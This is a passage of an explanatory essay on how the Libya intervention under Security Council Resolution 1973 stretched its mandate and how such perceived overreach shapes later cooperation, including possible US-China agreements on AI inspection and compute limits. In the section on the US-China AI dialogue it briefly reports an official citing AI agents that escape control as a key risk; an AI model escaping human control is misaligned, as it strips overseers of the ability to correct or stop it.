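# How Perceived Overreach of a Mandate Affects Later International Cooperation, from Libya to AI Agreements

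## What a mandate is, and what an AI agreement would delegate

A mandate is a power that a group of states grants to a state, coalition or agency, called the implementer, for a stated purpose and within stated limits. In March 2011 the United Nations Security Council granted a mandate to protect civilians in Libya by force, and the operation ended with the fall of the Libyan government. Russia had let the resolution pass, but it has complained ever since that the intervening states broke the terms. It cited Libya again when it vetoed a resolution in April 2026.

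The complaint matters for later cooperation between states because a new mandate often needs the consent of governments that remember the last one. It also matters for agreements on artificial intelligence. The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks. If they and others ever agree on binding rules, they will have to decide whether anyone outside their own governments may check compliance and act on a violation.

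### How the Security Council gives permission

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the UN General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A resolution on anything other than procedure needs nine votes in favour. Any permanent member can veto it by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members support it.

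A permanent member of the UN Security Council can abstain without blocking a resolution. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires the "concurring votes of the permanent members", which reads as though all five must vote yes, but members have treated abstention as no obstacle since the Council's earliest years. The International Court of Justice accepted this practice in a 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. A permanent member that abstains could have stopped the resolution alone, so its abstention amounts to permission, however grudging, whereas an elected member that abstains only withholds one of the nine votes needed. Russia and China both gave such permission by abstaining in the Libya vote.

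Permission of this kind is hard to take back. Unless the resolution has an end date, stopping the operation takes another resolution, which any permanent member can veto, including one whose own aircraft are doing the bombing. A government considering abstaining therefore has to judge everything the implementer might do later, most of which it cannot yet predict.

### Authority without an army

Chapter VII of the Charter sets out the Council's coercive powers. Under Article 39 the Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then impose sanctions under Article 41, such as cutting trade or transport links, or authorise force under Article 42. By joining the UN, states agree to carry out the Council's decisions.

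When the Council permits a war, it usually authorises "all necessary measures" or "all necessary means", which mean the same thing. It used the second phrase in November 1990 for the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait. The phrase leaves the methods open, so the limits have to come from the stated purpose and any express exclusions. This works fairly well if the purpose is something anyone can observe, like Iraqi troops leaving Kuwait. Protecting civilians has no such end point. Commanders and diplomats can, in good faith, give very different answers about how much of an army a coalition must destroy before civilians are safe from it.

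The Charter's drafters expected the Council to have troops at its disposal. Article 43 provides for special agreements under which member states would make forces available, but governments never concluded any. Governments do lend the UN peacekeepers for individual missions, usually with the host country's consent, but few of these missions could fight a national army. For a war, the Council therefore has to authorise willing states, which keep command of their own forces, pick the targets and decide when the job is finished. The Council can ask these states for reports, but it cannot recall their forces.

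The responsibility to protect (R2P), which UN members endorsed at a 2005 summit, is a reason for using these powers inside a single country. Members accepted that each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They also said they were ready to act through the Council, case by case, where a government manifestly fails to do so. R2P did not create a new legal right to use force or a way around the veto, and members did not endorse regime change, the removal of a government by outside pressure or force. But when the government itself is doing the killing, it is much harder to separate protecting the population from removing the government.

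### Force, inspection and punishment

Force is the most drastic power a mandate can grant. States can also authorise someone to inspect, or to declare that a party has broken the rules and punish it.

Inspection is a form of verification, which means checking whether parties are keeping an agreement. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites, measure the material there and compare the results with what the state has declared. The access they need for this also gives them information with other uses. The floor plan of a weapons plant is as helpful to someone planning an air strike as it is to an arms controller. Inspectors can therefore overreach by looking where their mandate does not allow, or by passing on what they see.

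Punishment needs a trigger, the event or decision that sets off a penalty, and states find it hard to agree on who controls it. If the penalty requires a vote of the UN Security Council, a veto holder can shield itself or a friend, but if one state can trigger it alone, that state can act over everyone else's objections. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran chose an arrangement closer to the second, which diplomats call snapback. Lifted UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

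An agreement can grant one of these powers without the others, and the risks to a state differ considerably. Governments can lift a mistaken sanction, though they can't undo all the damage it did. They can't take back what a rival has learned about the layout of a secret facility, or easily restore a government that a bombing campaign has toppled. A state could therefore consistently accept the threat of penalties but refuse to let inspectors in.

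### Why a belief is enough

Overreach is the use of a mandate beyond its purpose or limits. Perceived overreach is a belief among states that an implementer exceeded a mandate, whether or not the law supports that belief. The two can differ because a court seldom decides the question, which leaves each government to judge for itself. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no general power to review whether a coalition stayed within a Security Council resolution.

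A Council member relies on that private ruling at the next vote, because it votes according to what it expects the implementer to do with the text. If it believes the last implementer went beyond what the text allowed, it will tend to expect the same again, and it may insist on narrower wording or use its veto. A legal opinion that the earlier operation was lawful, however well argued, won't prevent this unless it persuades that government.

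Governments sometimes have reasons to profess a belief that they do not hold, or that did not affect their decision. A state that wants to protect an ally can give a respectable excuse for its veto by pointing to another party's earlier abuse of a mandate. So a speech that mentions Libya is only weak evidence that Libya changed the vote.

### The things an AI agreement would count

Companies train an AI model with software that adjusts a very large number of values inside the model until it performs well on the training data. The processing power this takes is called compute. The largest training runs use many thousands of specialised AI chips for weeks or months, in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a town.

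A training run's total compute is the number of chips, times the operations each can do per second, times the share of that capacity in actual use, times the length of the run in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do about 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of capacity for 100 days, would perform roughly 3.5 × 10^25 operations. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, so this run would exceed that threshold.

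Compute appeals to people who design rules because chips and buildings are physical. A few companies make the most advanced chips, and a very large data centre is hard to hide, whereas anyone with a copy of a model can duplicate it in minutes. But an inspector can't tell from the number of chips what they are computing, because the same hardware can train a dangerous model or serve an ordinary chatbot. To find out, the inspector would have to look at things that companies and armies guard closely. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this without exposing the secrets.

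An AI agreement could therefore delegate inspection powers, such as the right to enter data centres or read records of chip use. It could also delegate the power to declare that a developer had exceeded a limit, which would lead to a penalty.

The United States restricts chip exports on its own authority and can change the terms when it likes, so these existing controls are not a mandate granted by a group of states. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence. He credited this to President Trump's "very firm line".

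### What the United States and China have agreed

By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for incidents. They had announced no provisions for inspection or enforcement.

The talks grew out of trade diplomacy. On 20 September Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026) mentioned in one closing sentence that they had also discussed AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Bessent told CNBC that he hoped to start work on protocols so that the two sides would share an understanding of the main risks. According to the Hong Kong newspaper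 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, his examples were non-state actors and AI agents that escape control.

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed within days. It ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that day. Late that night the White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own version the next day.

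ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both texts. The American text established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology, with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text established an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". The White House also said that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which the Chinese text does not contain. These differences matter little for a series of meetings, but differences of that size could start a serious quarrel over a text that gave inspectors rights over data centres.

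Both versions include the incident channel, which some have compared to the Cold War "red telephone". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) says it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also notes that the fact sheet does not define an incident. Until the two sides agree on a definition, each government decides for itself what to report. The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), separately includes a promise to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication "as soon as possible".

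The US government showed little interest in going further. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Some Chinese commentary was more ambitious. In October, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), a piece on the agenda for the November dialogue, called for a common definition of "major risk", deadlines for reporting incidents, and some way of dealing with a side that fails to report. Consequences for failing to report would be a limited form of enforcement. These were one commentator's proposals, and neither government has announced anything similar.

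The outcome of the November exchange is unclear. On 10 November Bessent said the coming Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which mentions no session of the AI dialogue and no result from one. Five days after the meeting, a photo caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin column, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as set for November. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, but no shared testing standard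 or definition of an incident had emerged.

Back in the United States on 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi and President Biden had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding sounds much broader, but Bessent described its scope inconsistently. In remarks quoted by Reuters, he said at one point that it covered "any military decisions" and at another only "major" military actions. Xinhua attributed to Xi the general statement about human control but did not mention a military agreement.

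Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen noted on 28 November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Outsiders could hardly verify the promise, because the decision to launch an operation is made inside a chain of command. To confirm whether a person or a program made it, they would probably need to see procedures and software that both armed forces have good reason to keep secret.

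## How the Libya mandate grew from protecting civilians to removing a government

The Libya mandate, Resolution 1973, had 29 numbered paragraphs and was far more detailed than anything the United States and China have announced on AI. Governments still disagree about what it allowed.

Protests against Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled Libya since a coup in 1969, began in Benghazi on 15 February 2011. Human Rights Watch had counted 233 deaths by 21 February, a figure the law professor Terry cites in *The Libya intervention (2011)*, a critique of the operation. On 26 February the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1970, which imposed an arms embargo, put members of Gaddafi's circle under travel bans and asset freezes, and referred the situation to the International Criminal Court.

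Resolution 1970 did not authorize force, but Tladi recounts in *Security Council, the use of force and regime change* that an early draft would have let states use "all necessary measures" to get humanitarian agencies back into Libya. A few delegations insisted on deleting the phrase, against fierce resistance from the sponsors, and on adding a line that limited the resolution to non-military measures. Tladi, who was legal adviser to South Africa's UN mission at the time, thinks the episode may show that some governments already intended to use force. At the least, Council members knew what the phrase would permit three weeks before the vote on authorizing force in Libya.

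By mid-March government forces had retaken several towns and were closing in on Benghazi, the main opposition stronghold. One of Gaddafi's sons predicted that it would be over in 48 hours. On 12 March the Arab League asked the UN Security Council for a no-fly zone and for safe areas in places exposed to shelling. France and Britain drafted a resolution and Lebanon introduced it, according to *U.N. Security Council Approves No-Fly Zone over Libya* (Kellerhals, 2011). The Council adopted it on the evening of 17 March.

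### What the Council authorised

The resolution's full text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council Approves 'No-Fly Zone' over Libya* (2011). Most of the later dispute concerns paragraph 4, which allowed states to use all necessary measures to protect civilians and populated areas "under threat of attack", including Benghazi. States could act alone or through regional organisations, provided they notified the UN Secretary-General. The resolution does not mention NATO, which later ran the operation on this basis.

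In the same paragraph the Council excluded "a foreign occupation force of any form on any part of Libyan territory". That ruled out anything like the American occupation of Iraq, but not a handful of advisers attached to a rebel unit, because they would not control territory as an occupation force does. Inner City Press, a small news site that covers the UN, reported before the vote that some people doubted whether the wording would keep out all ground troops.

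The resolution dealt with the no-fly zone in separate paragraphs. The Council banned all flights over Libya except those for purposes such as delivering aid or evacuating people, and in paragraph 8 it authorised all necessary measures to enforce the ban. Enforcing a no-fly zone can mean bombing runways and radar, but it can't easily justify bombing a column of tanks, so a state that bombed tanks had to rely on paragraph 4.

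Resolution 1970 had banned arms supplies to all of Libya, including the rebels. Resolution 1973 tightened the embargo by calling on states to inspect suspect ships and aircraft. But in paragraph 4 the Council allowed all necessary measures "notwithstanding paragraph 9 of resolution 1970", the paragraph that contained the embargo. The Council did not explain whether those words only let the coalition bring its own weapons into Libya or also let outsiders arm the rebels if that would protect civilians.

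The reporting duties were light. States had to inform the Secretary-General immediately of the measures they took. For the no-fly zone, they also had to supply a concept of operations, and the Secretary-General had to report to the Council within seven days and then monthly. Nobody had to approve targets or show how a particular strike protected anyone. The Council created a panel of up to eight experts, initially for one year, to investigate violations of its sanctions, but it set up no equivalent panel for the bombing and put no time limit on it.

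Several paragraphs supported negotiation. The Council demanded an immediate ceasefire, stressed the need for a political solution, and noted that the Secretary-General and the African Union were sending envoys to encourage dialogue. It reaffirmed its commitment to Libya's sovereignty and did not call on Gaddafi to leave.

### Warnings on the night

Ten members voted in favour, none voted against, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. The United Nations' *General Assembly Elects Colombia, Germany, India, Portugal, South Africa* lists Bosnia and Herzegovina, Colombia, Gabon, Lebanon and Nigeria among the other elected members that year. Terry lists South Africa instead of India among the abstainers, but South Africa voted yes. Its vote mattered because a resolution needs nine votes in favour, so two more abstentions would have defeated this one.

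Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, complained that the sponsors had not explained who would enforce the resolution, how, or within what limits. In the same statement, quoted by Tladi, he warned that the text could "open the door to large-scale military intervention". According to the Polish research institute OSW (2011), Churkin said Russia abstained because civilians needed protection and the Arab League had requested a no-fly zone. The breadth of the text therefore did not surprise Russia, and its stronger complaint is that the coalition ignored the resolution's stated purpose.

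Li Baodong of China said that his country opposed force while peaceful means remained, and that it too had asked specific questions but received no answers. He said China had let the resolution pass because it attached great importance to the wishes of the Arab League and the African Union. The African Union, however, had rejected any foreign military intervention a week earlier.

India's representative, Manjeev Singh Puri, objected that the Council was acting on very little clear information and before the UN envoy had reported. India did not know which states would take part or with what forces. Brazil's ambassador, Maria Luiza Ribeiro Viotti, said the measures went beyond what the Arab League had requested and might do "more harm than good" to the civilians they were meant to protect.

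Germany made the plainest demand for Gaddafi's removal in the UN's summary of the speeches, but it would not vote for the bombing. Its ambassador, Peter Wittig, said the Council should tell Gaddafi and his associates "that their time is over" and that they must give up power at once. But Germany feared a long war with heavy loss of life, and it refused to contribute forces.

South Africa voted for the resolution and attached conditions that had no legal force. Its ambassador, Baso Sangqu, said he hoped that states would respect the "letter and spirit" of the text, and rejected unilateral intervention "under the pretext of protecting civilians".

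The sponsors gave reassurances. Susan Rice of the United States said the purpose was clearly to protect Libyan civilians, and that Libyans should decide their own future. Mark Lyall Grant of Britain said the regime had lost its legitimacy. The UN's summary does not record either of them, or the French foreign minister, Alain Juppé, describing the conditions under which the operation would end.

### From Benghazi to Sirte

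France, Britain and the United States began their attacks on 19 March. They hit air defences and the armoured forces approaching Benghazi, and the advance on the city stopped. This part of the operation fits the resolution best, because the strikes prevented an attack on a named city.

The coalition soon widened its target list. By 28 March it had flown 619 sorties, 365 of them strike missions. It had also bombed Sirte, Gaddafi's home town, which the rebels hoped to capture next. Terry quotes a question from a *New York Times* report about how the allies could justify hitting Gaddafi's forces in Sirte if the residents supported those forces and no civilians were under threat from them.

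Russia objected the same day. According to The Moscow Times' *Lavrov Says No UN Mandate for Strikes on Libya* (2011), Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov saw "clear contradictions" between the resolution, whose only aim was to protect civilians, and both the strikes on columns of Gaddafi's troops and the reports of support for the rebels. Around the same time, the head of the French air force, General Jean-Paul Paloméros, said that the coalition had achieved its goal of protecting civilians and that it was time for a strategic turning point. If the Council had defined an end state, his remark might have counted as evidence that the coalition had reached it.

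NATO took command of the whole operation on 31 March. Fourteen of its members were contributing by then, along with Sweden, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

On 11 April the South African president, Jacob Zuma, persuaded Gaddafi to accept an African Union plan that included an immediate ceasefire. The African Union also wanted Gaddafi to agree to talks with the opposition and to stay out of them himself. The rebels rejected the plan because it did not require him to resign at once. Britain's foreign secretary, William Hague, backed their refusal, and NATO's secretary general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, said it was too early for a ceasefire.

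There were reasons to distrust the offer. Libya's foreign minister had announced a ceasefire on 18 March, but government forces had kept fighting. A truce in April would also have left those forces surrounding Misrata, a rebel-held port they were shelling. But the Council had demanded a ceasefire, and nobody tested whether Gaddafi would keep the truce.

On 14 April, NATO's foreign ministers set out their conditions for ending operations. Gaddafi's forces had to stop all attacks on civilians and return to their bases, and the government had to let in humanitarian aid. The ministers did not require Gaddafi to resign. The next day, newspapers published *Libya's Pathway to Peace*, a joint article by the American, British and French leaders, Obama, Cameron and Sarkozy. They wrote that their mandate was to protect civilians and "not to remove Qaddafi by force", but also that "Qaddafi must go and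 go for good". They added that "so long as Qaddafi is in power, NATO must maintain its operations", both to protect civilians and to increase the pressure on the regime.

That last passage damaged the coalition's case more than the demand that Gaddafi leave, because a government can want a ruler gone and still use its aircraft only to protect civilians. Once the three leaders had promised to continue the bombing until he left, his departure became the condition for ending it, whatever NATO's ministers had agreed the day before. The *Friday File*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, described the article at the time as the leaders "doubling down on their commitment to oust Qaddafi".

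The bombing then moved closer to Gaddafi himself. NATO struck his control centre in Tripoli on 21 April and another building he used on 25 April. On 30 April it hit a house in the city, killing one of his sons and three grandchildren. NATO said it had attacked a command site and did not target individuals. It bombed the state television station in June. In July it bombed three television transmitters and a factory at Brega that made pipes for Libya's main water supply.

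Coalition members also helped the rebels on the ground. In late March, Juppé said the two resolutions did not provide for arms deliveries and that France wanted to interpret them strictly, but by the end of June France had acknowledged parachuting weapons to the rebels. Qatar also supplied arms, and British and French special forces gave the rebels training and intelligence.

Tripoli fell in late August, but NATO kept bombing in support of rebel attacks on the towns that still held out. On 20 October its aircraft hit a convoy leaving Sirte. NATO says it did not know Gaddafi was in the convoy. Rebel fighters captured him and he died in their custody. The Council voted a week later to end its authorisation on 31 October. By NATO's count, its aircraft had flown more than 26,500 sorties, including 9,700 strike sorties, and destroyed 5,900 military targets.

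### Did the text allow it?

NATO always maintained that it had stayed within Resolution 1973. President Obama had told Americans on 28 March that broadening the military mission to include regime change would be a mistake. On this account, the allies pursued Gaddafi's departure as a political aim through diplomacy and sanctions, while their aircraft served the separate, lawful purpose of protecting civilians.

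Lord Richards, who headed Britain's armed forces in 2011, later told the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's inquiry into the intervention that the aim of protecting civilians had "morphed almost ineluctably" into that of removing the government (*Oral evidence*). He said people had realised that protecting civilians almost certainly meant confronting Gaddafi and his regime.

According to Terry, the legal scholars Payandeh and Pippan defended the operation by arguing that removing the government could be a means of protecting civilians, even though the Council had not made it a goal. They reasoned that the phrase "all necessary measures" left the choice of means to the states that acted. Those states had to attack Gaddafi's army because it was the danger to civilians, and any attack on one side in a civil war helps the other. If the government would resume its assaults as soon as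 the aircraft left, they argued, civilians could not be safe while it survived.

The argument is strongest where government troops were still shelling a town, but it has no obvious limit. If the government's existence endangers civilians, then anything that weakens the government protects them, and the coalition would be as justified in bombing a television transmitter as a rocket launcher.

Terry considers the operation plainly unlawful. The Council authorised force to protect people "under threat of attack", and its mention of Benghazi showed that it meant a real and imminent danger, such as an army about to attack a city. The demand for a ceasefire, the support for dialogue, the commitment to Libyan sovereignty and an embargo that covered both sides all suggest that the Council expected the two parties to negotiate. Terry also points out that paragraph 4 protects civilians from anyone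 who might attack them. Amnesty International reported that rebels had tortured and killed suspected Gaddafi loyalists, but Terry could find no case in which NATO intervened to protect such people.

This argument is only partly convincing. The word "including" before "Benghazi" introduces an example and does not limit the mandate to places in the same position. Paragraph 4 also does not contain the word "imminent". Thirteen days later, the Council adopted Resolution 1975 on Côte d'Ivoire, where President Laurent Gbagbo had refused to accept defeat in an election. In that resolution, it confirmed the right of UN peacekeepers to use force to protect civilians "under imminent threat of physical violence". The Council could have set the same limit for Libya but did not.

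The comparison also helps the critics. In the Côte d'Ivoire resolution, the Council urged Gbagbo to step aside, which shows that it could call for a ruler to go when its members agreed. It had not done so with Gaddafi. Tladi nevertheless thinks that both resolutions implied that regime change was legitimate, and that this set them apart from earlier authorisations of force. By contrast, Garwood-Gowers (2013), in *The Responsibility to Protect and the Arab Spring*, finds the Libya mandate broadly consistent with what the Council had approved in earlier internal crises.

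Terry reads "notwithstanding paragraph 9" as confirming the arms embargo. This is hard to accept, because "notwithstanding" normally means "despite", so the wording gave the coalition at least some support for its arms deliveries. But the Council also tightened the embargo in the same resolution, which makes the deliveries harder to justify, and Juppé himself had taken the stricter view in March. An April 2011 briefing for the House of Commons likewise said the new resolution had not changed the embargo's terms.

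The final battles are the hardest part of the operation to defend. The same briefing had raised the possibility that the rebels would grow strong enough to do large-scale damage to a government-held town, and expressed doubt that the coalition would stop them. Something close to this happened in Sirte in the autumn. Civilians there were under threat of attack mainly from the forces NATO was supporting. By then the government had lost the capital and could not have marched on Benghazi.

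People also disagree about how much danger civilians faced before the intervention. In early March the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, and the country's top military officer, Admiral Mike Mullen, said they had no confirmation that Gaddafi's aircraft had fired on civilians. The historian Hugh Roberts, whom Terry quotes, denies that government forces had massacred anyone in the towns they retook. These are reasons to doubt that the Council should have authorised force, but they have little bearing on what the coalition could lawfully do once the Council had authorised it.

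The House of Commons committee published its report, *Libya*, on 14 September 2016. It did not accept the British government's account of the threat or the aim. The committee found that the coalition had secured Benghazi within about a day, and that by the summer a limited intervention to protect civilians had drifted into an opportunist policy of regime change. According to the Daily Monitor's *British government defends its role in Libya campaign*, the committee also found that the government had relied on "erroneous assumptions and an incomplete understanding of the evidence" and had selectively taken Gaddafi's threats at face value.

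The government replied in November that its actions had "undoubtedly" saved civilian lives, because Gaddafi had the means and motive to carry out his threats. It rejected the charge of regime change. The committee was judging British policy and had no authority to interpret the resolution. Its findings still carry some weight because its members were criticizing their own country, which had helped draft the resolution and carry out the bombing.

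The strikes on forces attacking or besieging towns fall within paragraph 4 on any reasonable reading. The legality of the arms deliveries is doubtful. The support for the assault on Sirte and the refusal to stop while Gaddafi remained look like overreach. Churkin's best-known complaint is weaker than the objections to those actions. In December 2011 he told reporters that a no-fly zone used to mean that nobody flew and now meant "free-wheeling bombing", according to Global Issues' *Security Council Remains Grounded by Political Manipulation* (2011). But the coalition had never relied on the no-fly zone alone. Russia had also let paragraph 4 through, and Churkin had said on the night of the vote where it might lead.

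### Why the critics could not call a halt

Nobody had the authority to impose any of these readings during the war. The Council could have clarified its own resolution, but members of the coalition could block any ruling on their own conduct. France, Britain and the United States could each veto a new resolution, and a formal statement by the Council's president requires the agreement of all fifteen members.

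In paragraph 28, the Council promised to keep its measures under review and to strengthen, suspend or lift them at any time, depending on how the Libyan authorities behaved. It made no provision for reviewing the coalition's conduct.

A resolution to end the mandate early would have faced the same three vetoes. The critics probably also lacked the nine votes needed to pass it, since the five abstainers and South Africa made only six.

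Long before Libya, lawyers had seen that the Council could lose control over states that fight in its name. Tladi summarises the work of Niels Blokker, who looks for a reasonably narrow aim, a time limit and a duty to report in full when judging whether the Council has kept enough control. Resolution 1973's aim was fairly narrow, since protecting civilians is narrower than restoring peace and security. But the resolution had no time limit, and its duty to inform the Secretary-General fell well short of full reporting. Later in 2011, Brazil proposed closer monitoring of such operations.

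Tladi also discusses Erika de Wet's proposal for getting around the veto. De Wet argues that an authorisation should lapse without a vote once most of the permanent members have stopped supporting the operation, or once no more than seven of the Council's fifteen members still support it. Neither condition would have been met in Libya, because three of the five permanent members were running the operation, and nine of the ten governments that had voted yes would have remained even if South Africa had withdrawn its support. Tladi notes that the first condition is unlikely ever to be met, because the same three states are usually the ones seeking permission to use force.

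If the Council had authorised force for only 90 days, the coalition would have needed a new resolution by the middle of June. By then NATO had bombed Gaddafi's compound and the television station, and its members' leaders had publicly demanded that he go. Russia or China could have vetoed the resolution, or asked for a ceasefire or a narrower target list in return for letting it pass. The disadvantage of an expiry date is that it would have given Gaddafi a reason to hold out until June. But the coalition could evidently operate under a deadline. NATO's own governing council, where Russia and China had no vote, approved the operation for 90 days at a time and renewed it twice, in June and September.

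The mandate ended when the states carrying it out considered their work finished, although Libya's new leaders had asked NATO to stay until the end of the year. On 27 October, the Council, including the NATO allies on it, voted unanimously to end the mandate.

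## How one overreach changes what a rival will permit next

By the autumn of 2011, Brazil, China, India, Russia and South Africa had come to oppose how NATO was using the Libya mandate. Six of the Security Council's ten elected members, including Lebanon, Nigeria and Portugal, still supported the operation. These governments had watched the same war, and many had raised the same concerns in March.

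### Trust for a stated purpose

Gallagher and Wheeler (2021), in *Trust or Perish?*, explain the difference by how much each government had initially trusted France, Britain and the United States. They define trust as expecting no harm from someone who could always betray you. Trust is bounded to a particular matter, so a government can trust another to honour a trade deal without trusting it to run a bombing campaign. Before trusting another government, it considers that government's ability, integrity and intent.

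They describe distrust as an active belief that the other side cannot be trusted. They place ambivalence, a term borrowed from workplace research, between trust and distrust. An ambivalent government thinks the other side may behave well but lacks enough evidence to count on it.

Gallagher and Wheeler call the seven elected members that voted for Resolution 1973 "trusting authorizers", but stress that this trust was narrow. South Africa attached its conditions, Nigeria pointed to the ban on an occupation force, and Colombia said it had not voted for "the indiscriminate use of force".

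They describe all five abstainers as ambivalent. Russia and China would plausibly have voted yes if they had trusted the three Western powers, and would most likely have used the veto if they had distrusted them. Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, was trying to improve relations with the United States and had agreed a nuclear arms treaty with President Obama the year before. China deferred to the regional organisations and could also point to something like Libyan consent, because Libya's UN delegation had defected to the rebels. Germany doubted the strategy more than the intentions behind it, and later defended the operation.

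Inferring an attitude from a vote in this way is risky, because a government that distrusted the coalition might still have abstained to avoid being seen blocking the rescue of civilians. Gallagher and Wheeler consider this possibility and find no compelling evidence that Russia or China distrusted Western intentions at the time. But they also think Russia would almost certainly have decided differently if Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, had been president. If so, the ambivalence was largely Medvedev's, and it is hard to speak of a single Russian attitude.

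They mainly dispute the common view that the Council trusted the coalition, felt betrayed and then distrusted it. Of the five governments that turned against the operation, only South Africa had trusted the coalition beforehand. The other four went from ambivalence to distrust. This change was smaller than a loss of trust, but it mattered more for later votes because two of the four hold vetoes. The common view also leaves out the six elected members that never turned against the operation.

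In March 2011, India complained about sparse information and an unclear plan. By September 2012, its criticism had shifted to motive, with its ambassador saying that the powers had acted in Libya "in the fulfilment of a larger objective".

Gallagher and Wheeler partly blame the coalition's discourtesy. They say it ignored three South African requests for a ceasefire to let aid through, although one of the three Council meetings they cite was on 26 February, before the bombing began. They doubt that more courtesy would have been enough, because no explanation could have given the coalition a mandate for regime change.

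### A rule for when to permit

A simple model makes it easier to see why some governments moved and others did not. Suppose a state gains *b* if the implementer keeps to the mandate and loses *c* if the implementer stretches it, and suppose it thinks stretching has probability *p*. If refusing costs it nothing, permission is worth (1 − *p*)*b* − *pc* on average. That is positive when

*p* < *b* / (*b* + *c*).

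In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* (1982), the sociologist James Coleman gave the same rule for trust between people, which he treated as a bet. One of his examples was a London banker who lent a Norwegian shipowner £200,000 within minutes of a phone call. The banker should lend if the odds of repayment are better than the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. Coleman noted that people often know the stakes fairly well but the probability poorly, so they look for information about the person they are dealing with. For a rival deciding whether to permit another mandate, the last mandate provides such information.

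As an illustration, let *b* = 1 and *c* = 3, so that the state permits the mandate if *p* is below 0.25. The state believes that one in five implementers stretches mandates 80% of the time and that the rest do so 10% of the time. Then *p* = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24, so the state narrowly permits the mandate.

Now the implementer stretches the mandate. Of the 0.24 probability that this would happen, 0.16 came from the first kind of implementer. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the state is dealing with that kind rises from one in five to 0.16/0.24, or two thirds. For the next mandate, *p* = 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.1, or about 0.57, so the state refuses.

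For the state to permit a mandate again, safeguards would have to cut the loss *c* from 3 to below about 0.76, for instance by letting the state stop an operation early, or the gain *b* would have to rise to nearly 4, as it might in a much worse emergency. A state that loses only 0.7 from a stretched mandate has a limit of about 0.59, so it still permits the next one even after drawing the same conclusion about the implementer.

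| Loss if the mandate is stretched (*c*) | Highest *p* the state accepts | Before the overreach (*p* = 0.24) | After it (*p* ≈ 0.57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.59 | permits | permits |
| 3 | 0.25 | permits | refuses |
| 20 | 0.05 | refuses | refuses |

Good conduct could repair the damage. With these numbers, one faithfully kept mandate would lower *p* to about 0.32 and a second to about 0.16, low enough for the middle state to permit again. But if that state has a veto and uses it, there is no further mandate to observe, so its distrust can last long after the implementer has changed. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) analyzes related models, in which private misperceptions can trap two sides in conflict and limited memory produces cycles.

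All this assumes that the state thinks the implementer stretched the mandate. A government that believed NATO had kept to Resolution 1973 would instead lower its estimate from 0.24 to about 0.14. Portugal and Russia could therefore both have drawn honest conclusions from Libya and ended up with estimates further apart.

The model also explains the overreach by the kind of implementer, which may be the wrong lesson. Lord Richards thought the move from protecting civilians to removing Gaddafi was almost unavoidable. If he was right, any coalition with that task would have done much the same, and a government should become wary of the task itself. A narrower mandate might reassure it, but a different implementer would not.

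Governments sometimes rely on a third party's judgement. Coleman distinguished advisers, who lose only credibility if they vouch for the wrong person, from guarantors, who must cover the loss. In 2011 the Arab League acted as an adviser to China in this sense. Its request made it easier for China to permit the intervention, but the League had pledged nothing that China could claim once the bombing widened.

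### Do governments judge each other by past conduct?

Some scholars would reject the step in which *p* rises. *The Credibility of Power* (Press 2004) studies German decisions in the crises of the 1930s. It argues that German leaders believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured Britain and France and dismissed them when it shifted towards Germany, regardless of whether those countries had kept earlier commitments. On this view, a government deciding whether to permit an intervention could judge correctly without considering Libya, by asking what the implementer wants in the country concerned and whether it has the means to get it.

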